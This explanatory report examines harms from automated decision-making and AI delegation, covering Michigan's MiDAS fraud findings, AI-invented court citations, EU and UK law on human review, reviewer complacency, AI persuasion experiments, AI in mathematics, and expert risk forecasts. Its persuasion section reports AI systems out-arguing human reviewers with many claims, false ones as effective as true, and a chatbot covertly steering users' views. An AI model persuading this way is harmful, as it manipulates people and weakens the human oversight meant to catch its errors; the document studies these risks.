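Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide that people had committed fraud. MiDAS made an error similar to Robodebt's. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread the income an employer had reported for a quarter over every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. If the resulting figures didn't match the claimant's reports, the claimant was sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and had ten days to reply.

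Certain answers to the questionnaire, or a failure to answer it, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The questionnaire went to an online mailbox that people had little reason to check once they stopped claiming benefits. If someone didn't appeal the finding within 30 days, the agency could start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that no human had reviewed most of the cases from 2013 to 2015, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

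In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The results allow a rare comparison between cases with and without a human investigator.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

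Together that is about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70%. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) adds that most of those cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone. They may still have owed a repayment, though not a fraud penalty.

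The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators stopped some false accusations, but it doesn't prove this, because the agency may have sent them a different mix of cases. Even after a person became involved, 44% of the findings were wrong, which fits the trials in which human reviewers missed many of a system's errors. The agency's ordinary decisions were not very reliable either. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the decisions appealed to them, although people probably appeal most often when they have a good case.

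A local television station, FOX 17, spent about a year reporting on innocent people whom the agency had fined. The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking MiDAS, and in spring 2016 the state's auditor criticised how it explained accusations to claimants (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)). Michigan Public (2016) reported that by late 2016 the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million to about $155 million in five years, and that the legislature had taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The state therefore had a financial reason not to examine the fines too closely.

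After its review, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action that began in 2015 ended in January 2024 with a further $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The group was so small partly because the courts excluded anyone from whom the state had first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*). Many of those people had waited too long to sue, and they may not have known how to challenge the accusation.

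### Did the institutions fail or recover?

On one reading of these cases, institutions did serious damage by trusting a machine. The Australian royal commission called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An officer who had to phone an employer would often have learned, for example, that the claimant had stopped work in December. Once officers stopped making these calls, claimants had to prove their innocence, and the office no longer received the facts that would have corrected its mistakes.

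But "trusting a machine" is a poor description of what the people in charge did. Australian ministers and officials had reason to doubt that their method was lawful, and staff had used it by hand. Dutch judges upheld ruinous repayments without using an algorithm. All three governments stood to gain money by finding more overpayments, and in two of the places politicians were promising to be tough on fraud. Software made it cheap to apply a harsh policy to far more people. That is displacement, and it did damage, but rising AI capability did not cause it, since a spreadsheet could have done Robodebt's arithmetic.

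These cases can also be read as the institutions correcting themselves. Each policy ended, the governments returned money, and the inquiries were frank about who was responsible. This is good evidence that such harm can be reversed. But the correction came mostly from people outside the offices concerned, and the official watchdogs did much less well. The Robodebt royal commission found it disheartening that checks such as the Ombudsman's office had been so ineffective (Self-Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

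Amato said it was "really obvious" from her own debt that the government had averaged her income over the whole year. A claimant could find the error with a payslip and a calculator, and a journalist could explain it in a paragraph. The Dutch affair took longer to come to light, perhaps partly because parents didn't receive reasons. The recoveries are therefore more reassuring about simple errors than about decisions nobody can explain.

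Inquiries also miss mistakes nobody has noticed, and the same agency can make errors in people's favor as well as against them. A later audit in Michigan found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time because it had programmed its software incorrectly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

### Invented cases in real courts

Language models have already caused errors in court decisions, and courts have caught some of them quickly. A woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, saying she had never been properly notified of it. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (June 2025), the state's Court of Appeals noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. It also noted that the lawyer's appeal brief contained more invented cases, probably from generative AI. The court threw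 out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

Judges' staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained errors such as false quotations. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, one judge said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and the other said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, within days in Mississippi and after about three weeks in New Jersey.

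In June 2025, the High Court in England ruled on two cases together, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities the claimant's side cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that anyone who misled a court this way could face contempt proceedings.

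These cases support the critics who expect professional duties to limit the harm. A court has an opposing lawyer who is paid to find mistakes, a public record, a higher court and penalties for carelessness. The Georgia order still got through the first of these checks and was corrected only because the wife appealed. An invented case is also unusually easy to catch, since anyone can look it up. A judge's use of a one-sided summary of the evidence from a chatbot would be much harder to notice, because every citation in the ruling could be genuine.

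### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

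The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, because an office could have someone click "approve" and say that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By similar reasoning, a benefits office that stopped payments whenever a vendor's score was high might not escape Article 22 by having an officer sign each letter.

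The same court ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used her data to reach an automated decision, and that a formula alone is not enough. A mobile phone company had refused the claimant a €10-a-month contract because of a credit check.

Article 22 has had some effect in individual disputes. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied it to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in some of the decisions was little more than symbolic. But the law didn't end the Dutch childcare policy, which continued for more than a year after the law took effect. In December 2021, after the damage was done, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office, another part of the state, €2.75 million for the way it had used people's nationality.

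The right also does not cover anyone whose case got a genuine human review, even if the reviewer's judgement was poor. It does not protect the woman who leaves her partner on a chatbot's advice either, because in law she made the decision herself.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

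The high-risk list includes systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping judges to research or apply the law. It covers only systems intended for those uses, so it may not cover a judge's private use of a general-purpose chatbot, and it does not cover people asking a chatbot about their own lives.

None of this has been tested yet. The Act, as passed in 2024, would have applied these duties to uses such as benefits and hiring from 2 August 2026. Under a deal EU lawmakers reached in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the duties start are mostly exempt until someone changes them significantly, but under the 2024 text, those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

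Even when the duties apply, they may not produce good oversight. Telling reviewers about automation bias helps little if they lack the time or independent evidence to disagree with the system. The Act sets no minimum share of a system's mistakes that a reviewer must catch, so an office could comply and still oversee its system no better than Michigan's investigators did.

### Britain relaxes the rule

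Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since moved away from Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health or ethnicity.

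Britain now normally allows automated decisions instead of forbidding them, with protections after a decision that are similar to the EU's. To use these protections, a claimant has to notice that something is wrong and ask for a person to review the decision. In Australia and Michigan, many people did neither because letters went to old addresses or messages sat in unread mailboxes. The change is too recent to show whether British organisations will automate more decisions or how many people will challenge them.

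### Appeals and paying for mistakes

Appeals correct only the decisions that people contest. In Michigan, claimants had resolved just 4,955 cases by appeal before the agency reviewed the other 62,784, most of which had been decided wrongly. Requiring someone other than the claimant to act can therefore matter more than adding another level of appeal. If an office had to show an independent auditor a sample of its decisions every month, claimants wouldn't have to uncover a pattern of errors case by case.

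The Australian royal commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, a clear route to a review, plain explanations, and public access to the rules the software follows. The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider a new legal framework and an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

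Liability gives an organisation a reason to check its decisions before anyone complains, provided people can sue. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process if no other remedy was available. It had not ruled this way before, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports. A few weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had all but ruled out such claims under the federal constitution unless Congress authorises them, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). Whether a wrongly accused person can get damages may therefore depend on whether a state or a federal agency accused her.

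Australian claimants who wanted to show more than carelessness had to argue "misfeasance in public office". They would have needed to prove that particular officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that those officials also knew of or recklessly ignored the harm. Beach remarked that this is not easy to prove, and the claim became realistic only after the royal commission had forced the release of the documents. An office that honestly misunderstood its own software would probably not be liable on this ground.

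Private companies have less protection. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. New EU rules on defective products, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They cover injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so they would not help someone whose only loss was an unpaid benefit.

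## Whether more capable AI would do more damage or less

The prediction is about highly capable AI systems, but most of the evidence comes from weaker ones. A capable system would probably not have made Robodebt's mistake, for example, since it could work out that a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in one fortnight. Whether better systems would do more damage or less depends partly on the kind of damage.

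More capable AI should do less error damage, which is the harm caused by wrong decisions, such as a demand for money that nobody owes. But it may do more displacement damage, which is what people lose when AI takes over a task, because people use a better system more and check it less. Displacement damage can occur even when every decision is right.

Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, argues that AI does harm by doing tasks well, because people who hand it those tasks miss the practice of doing them. On this view, a ministry consists largely of accumulated judgement, such as knowing which budget line hides a problem. In a UK government trial, an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. Šucha expects such savings to become a reason to employ fewer people, starting with the junior staff who are still learning. The ministry wouldn't notice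 the loss of judgement, because it measures its output, which would hold up. The trial measured only the time saved, so the rest of the argument is a forecast.

### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

Suppose a benefits office uses AI for 10,000 decisions a year. The AI gets 10% of them wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 400 wrong decisions. The office then buys a better system that gets 2% wrong. Because it works so well, the office uses it for 100,000 decisions a year, and reviewers grow careless and catch only 10% of the errors, which leaves 1,800 wrong decisions. The share of decisions that are wrong after review has fallen from 4% to 1.8%, but the number has more than quadrupled.

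The table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Decisions | AI errors | Errors caught | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 10,000 | 10% | 60% | 400 |
| Better AI, nothing else changes | 10,000 | 2% | 60% | 80 |
| Better AI, careless reviewers | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 180 |
| Better AI, more decisions | 100,000 | 2% | 60% | 800 |
| Better AI, more decisions, careless reviewers | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 1,800 |

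The result depends on how many decisions the office makes. If it still made 10,000, even reviewers who caught nothing would let through only 200 errors, half as many as before. With careless reviewers, more than 400 errors get through only if the office makes more than about 22,000 decisions.

The effect also depends on what happened to the other 90,000 people before. If officers decided those cases by hand and got 5% wrong, they made 4,500 errors on top of the 400, so the better system has cut the total from 4,900 to 1,800. It does more harm than before only if officers got fewer than about 1.6% wrong. But if the extra decisions are investigations that nobody would otherwise have opened, as most of Robodebt's were, all the additional errors are new harm. If they are answers to people who used to get no help, most of the 90,000 are better off.

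Even careful reviewers might catch a smaller share of a better system's errors, because the mistakes it still makes are probably harder to spot. Either way, the office becomes more vulnerable to a drop in the system's accuracy. Suppose the benefit rules change and the system's error rate goes back to 10% for a year. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would leave 4,000 wrong decisions, while those who catch 10% would leave 9,000. Displacement damage can turn into error damage in this way, and it would not show up in the office's figures until the error rate rose.

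### Does better AI make reviewers careless?

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the Procter & Gamble experiment, tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which they had.

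Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each applicant and opened more of the application than those with the 85% system. They were also slightly more accurate on a scale that accounted for their confidence. The difference in how often they chose correctly could have been due to chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a problem with the common reading of the experiment as evidence that good AI leads to bad decisions. Collins estimates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The better system would have scored 85% by itself. Recruiters who accepted all its recommendations would have scored 85% too, so those using it must have wrongly overruled it in at least a tenth of their decisions. Better AI did make recruiters put in less effort, but they lost the most accuracy by disagreeing with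 it when it was right.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Recruiters read that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected them more than the percentages did. Collins is more confident about the results for time and effort.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model illustrates what might happen as AI improves further. A reviewer can accept the machine's answer without effort, or work to find the right answer herself. If she values a correct decision ten times as much as avoiding that work, she checks only when the machine's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. She is always right when the machine is useless, because she checks everything, and when it is perfect, even though she checks nothing. In between, she accepts some answers that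 look safe but are wrong. Her accuracy therefore falls at first as the machine improves, then rises again.

Even in a model built to show the danger of good AI, very good AI is safe as far as accuracy goes. But the model assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort always gets the right answer, whereas the real recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time without AI. It also leaves out the effect of losing practice. A reviewer who stops checking for several years may no longer be able to find the right answer, however hard she tries.

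Complacency can arise without laziness or boredom, because errors take longer to find as an AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a proper check takes half an hour and always catches an error if there is one. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, an officer spends an average of five hours checking for each error she finds. When it is wrong 2% of the time, she spends 25 hours. A manager who compared those figures might cut the checking even if the officer wanted to continue. That can be the right decision if the manager has also considered the harm from a year in which the system goes wrong.

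The same problem occurs with other kinds of automation. Dell'Acqua mentions crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot, which US regulators have investigated, and Šucha notes that airlines keep their pilots in practice by having them fly by hand. A benefits officer has days to take over, rather than the seconds a driver has, but may never find out that something has gone wrong, whereas a driver finds out immediately.

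### When the adviser can out-argue the reviewer

An attentive reviewer may still approve a bad decision if the AI system persuades her to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

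| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

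The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up.

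This matters for anyone who relies on human oversight. An officer who questions a flagged file could get a reply containing dozens of claims, with no time to check them and little sense of which are false. But the result also suggests that an office could reduce the problem by limiting the system to a few short reasons, each supported by a document.

In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, most of these effects had gone. The shift in political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and people who had talked to AI no longer gave detectably more. But a temporary effect is enough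 to decide a donation or a vote taken the same day, and a woman who sends a message ending her relationship may not be able to restore it if she later changes her mind.

Earlier persuasion studies mostly paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot like the commercial ones, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly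 argued its case moved opinion by 21 points.

A large part of the problem was that the chatbot had few chances to mention the policy. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but the share reached only 60%. On the researchers' full scale of opinion, the stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If all of it came from that 60%, their average effect was about 0.06, still far below the 0.36 from open argument, so a passing remark evidently persuades much less than a whole conversation.

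However, the comparison favors open persuasion because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If that effect later shrank as much as those in Hackenburg's experiments, about 0.05 would remain.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, and that seems right for elections. Their conclusion is less reassuring about personal decisions. A chatbot seldom gets to discuss universal basic income because people seldom bring it up, but someone who asks whether to leave her partner has raised the subject herself and wants to hear the argument. A reviewer has to read what the system has written because that is her job. In both cases the AI already has the chance to persuade that it lacked in the stealth experiment.

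Persuasiveness does not necessarily rise in proportion to a model's capability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. As a group, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but some were clearly more persuasive than others, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A model's persuasiveness may therefore depend on how the company trains it as well as on how capable it is.

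### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of highly capable AI entering an institution. It also makes the two kinds of damage unusually easy to tell apart. Because the AI's proofs are correct, any harm it is doing to mathematics comes mostly from displacement rather than from errors.

In early September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Thousands of AI agents took 88 hours to find it, according to Hong's *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* (2026), a Korean news report. A week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that a solution used to be a sign that somebody had understood something new, which mathematicians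 then spent years explaining, simplifying and teaching. They objected that AI companies use the same problems as a benchmark and announce results "in a rush", before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

The medallists fear losing what they call the "human transmission chain between mathematicians", in which students learn by working on problems and ideas pass from person to person. This fear closely matches the second and third links of the prediction.

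Relations between colleagues already show signs of strain. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations just before OpenAI's announcement. Hong reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their work and imitating an approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Terence Tao, one of the 25, wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians may therefore stop telling each other what they are working on, which would damage a relationship the whole field depends on.

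More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, wrote *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is a human proof spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. That is plausible for one great theorem, but less so if important proofs arrive faster than people can study them.

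In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) questions how well the profession worked before AI, as Perlman did for courts. The medallists write that their profession nurtures students and ideas "with great care", and Pachter answers that it has not. If Pachter is right, AI is damaging something less valuable than the declaration suggests, though a field that already neglects its students could also come to neglect them more.

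Even a single use of AI can bring both gain and loss. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Coda Story about giving Claude a problem that had been too hard to solve alone. Claude solved it in 30 minutes. Messerschmidt was relieved to be spared a dead end, but also disconcerted. Mathematicians learn partly from dead ends, and nobody has measured how much students lose by avoiding them.

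### How mathematicians are adapting

Mathematicians began writing new rules before the September declaration. The Leiden Declaration grew out of a workshop in September 2025, according to Leiden University (2026). The Next Web reports that it covers credit for human work and the integrity of proofs, and calls for public computing facilities so that researchers don't have to depend on companies. One of its signatories, Peter Scholze, thinks about mathematics without AI and mostly avoids reading text that AI has written. Scholze has a Fields Medal and can work this way, but a doctoral student competing for a job with people who use AI may not be able to.

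Nobody has settled who should get the credit for AI-generated papers. In about mid-May 2026, some mathematicians began posting to arXiv, a free online archive, many papers that they described as generated by AI and verified by humans. Others followed, and soon several such papers appeared every day. Readers can't tell from that description how much of the thinking was the author's. Universities use credit to decide whom to hire, so if a paper no longer shows what its author can do, they will need another way to find out.

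Mathematics is an institution under strain, and mathematicians have responded within months, much faster than the governments behind Robodebt or the Dutch benefits affair. So far they have produced rules about conduct, but there is very little evidence about results. They can decide whom to hire and how to teach, but they can't stop a company from solving a problem.

Courts and benefits offices won't necessarily follow the same course as mathematics, where the harm is milder in some ways. Nobody has to obey a proof, and people who don't understand one can leave it for ten years and return to it, whereas a claimant loses her income on the day the office stops paying. Too many investigations also harm the people investigated, while too many proofs mainly waste readers' time. But AI has become capable in mathematics sooner than in most fields, so mathematicians have had less time to prepare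 than judges or social workers may get.

### What capable AI could improve

More capable AI could also strengthen relationships and institutions, most obviously by providing expertise. A better chatbot would ask about the symptom that a patient in the Oxford trial forgot to mention. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that AI advice can show people options they would never have considered, and that it might make decisions more varied by giving marginalised people new resources.

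More capable AI could also help people challenge official decisions. In the benefits office example, suppose that capable chatbots helped half of the 1,800 wronged claimants win an appeal. That would leave 900 people wronged, still more than the original 400 but far fewer than if claimants had to find the errors alone. For this to work, the office would have to give claimants its reasons and the evidence it used, and employ enough people to hear the appeals.

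A second possible gain is consistency. If one officer stops payments to 10 of every 100 similar claimants and another stops payments to 30, some people lose their income because of which officer handled their case. A single system could treat them alike. It would also repeat any mistake for everyone, as the argument about shared systems predicts, but a uniform mistake is easier to correct in one respect, because once a court has found it, the office can search for every case with the same fault. This only helps if the office reviews the other cases after the first successful challenge, which the Australian government refused to do for years under Robodebt.

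Capable AI could also give better advice by disagreeing with people. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a bigger effect than open argument had in their own study. The same ability might get a husband to consider his wife's side of a quarrel. But a company would have to sell a chatbot that challenges its users, although most people prefer one that flatters them. Somebody would also have to check that the chatbot's arguments are true, because results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that users can't tell. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, if the charities can get access to equally good models.

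These gains don't prevent displacement damage, which needs its own remedies. Šucha proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can still do without AI and track the gap. Suppose officers judge 98 of 100 test files correctly with the system, but their score without it falls from 90 this year to 75 in three years. The office is then losing the ability to check its own decisions, even though claimants have noticed nothing. Šucha also proposes that institutions decide which tasks AI may take over and which judgements people must keep making. For example, AI could screen evidence for a minister while officials still draft the options, because no later result would show whether AI had left out a good option.

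Practicing without AI need not take much time. The civil servants in the UK trial saved a little over two hours a week, so half an hour of unaided work a week would use less than a quarter of the time saved. Šucha worries that no manager has a reason to set aside that time, since the savings appear in this year's budget and nobody is responsible for whether the staff could manage without AI in five years.

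## Expert forecasts and how the prediction could be tested

No one has yet observed how five years of relying on highly capable AI affects an office or a marriage, so some researchers have asked experts what they expect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts from 37 countries rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030.

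The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without learning who gave which answer. After each round, they see a summary of the group's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. The anonymity is meant to help experts judge arguments on their merits instead of deferring to the most famous person on the panel. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

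Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or research on AI risk, or three substantial publications on the subject. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or after a nomination, 163 completed the survey. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, policymakers, risk managers at large companies and staff of national AI safety institutes. A judge or couples' therapist who had never worked on AI would not have qualified, although either might know more than the panel about how courts or couples recover from damage.

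For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Someone who gave 60 points to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 10 to level 5 expected an average severity of 3.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts rated each risk twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming that governments and organisations take cost-effective ones.

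### What the panel expected from delegation

Of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy" is the closest to the prediction. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control, either of which could leave people disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled". On the panel, 127 people said they had expertise in this risk. It was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which included cyberattacks and the concentration of power. But even with cost-effective precautions, the experts on average put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10%.

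Damage to relationships falls mostly under a different risk, "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions weaker social ties. That risk ranked 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when everyone on the panel, including people who had not rated it, chose the three risks that worried them most.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what experts cared about. The scale listed ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but had no entry for relationships or lost skills. An expert who expected millions of friendships to weaken would have had no obvious place to record it, so the low rank is poor evidence that relationships are safe.

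An outcome could also count as catastrophic on this scale even if society gained overall. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic range even in a flourishing economy. Some panellists may have used the wrong threshold, because it appears as $20 billion, not $100 billion, in comments on fraud and cyberattacks.

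The experts disagreed widely in their written comments on loss of agency. One put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new precautions and 5% with them, and held users mainly responsible for delegating wisely. Another had come to see developers as primarily responsible, because they decide how much autonomy a system leaves its users. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could "just turn off". The researchers picked these comments to illustrate different arguments, so the comments don't show how common each view was.

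Across all the risks, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The study set a formal test of consensus only for questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Its severity results are averages, and an average of 8% could mean that every expert said 8%, or that most said 2% and a few said 50%.

In the study, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe averaged above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming nobody took new precautions. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining these figures into one overall probability, because one event could belong to several risk categories.

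### Essays on human connection

Elon University took a more open approach in 2026, asking hundreds of experts to write about how people can stay resilient as AI spreads. Imagining the Digital Future's *Heart & Soul*, one of the collection's 11 chapters, contains 20 essays, mostly about human connection. Many of the contributors expect AI to weaken it. This is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because the editors grouped the essays by theme. Elon's question also assumed the prediction's first link, since it stated that AI would probably play "a much more significant role in shaping our decisions".

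The essays are more useful for their explanations, some of which researchers could test. The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh argues that courts, hospitals and schools will let AI make more decisions because they already judge people by fixed criteria, and a system that seems to predict better will gain authority. Aneesh expects this to happen faster in societies where family ties have weakened. If so, people in countries where more adults live alone should start using AI advice sooner than people elsewhere with similar incomes and internet access.

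Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection at the Clayton Christensen Institute, expects AI to compete with people by offering companionship to the lonely and help on demand. Fisher thinks face-to-face relationships are less vulnerable than online ones. If so, a study that followed people for several years should find that they lose touch with online friends first. Other essays make predictions that are harder to test. For example, the astrophysicist Marina Cortês warns of what could be "the most serious pandemic humanity has seen", but the warning covers phones and other digital devices as well as AI.

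### Why agreement is weak evidence here

No expert has had feedback on forecasts about societies that delegate decisions to highly capable AI, because no such society has existed. Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn the next day whether it rained, and over the years they can correct a habit of being too confident.

Asking more experts helps only with errors that differ from one expert to the next. Suppose 100 experts estimate a probability, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points in a random direction. Averaging their answers reduces the typical error to about 2 points. But if the same mistaken argument also raised every estimate by 10 points, the average would still be about 10 points too high, even with 1,000 experts.

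AI risk specialists read many of the same things. For example, one panellist's comment on loss of agency mentions "gradual disempowerment", the title of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and they cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. The Delphi method can also bring experts' ratings closer together, since those who see the group's ratings may move towards the middle without having learned anything.

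The panel's members could also share the opposite error. They gave their final answers in November 2025, before AI solved several famous problems in mathematics, and may have underestimated how capable AI would be by 2030.

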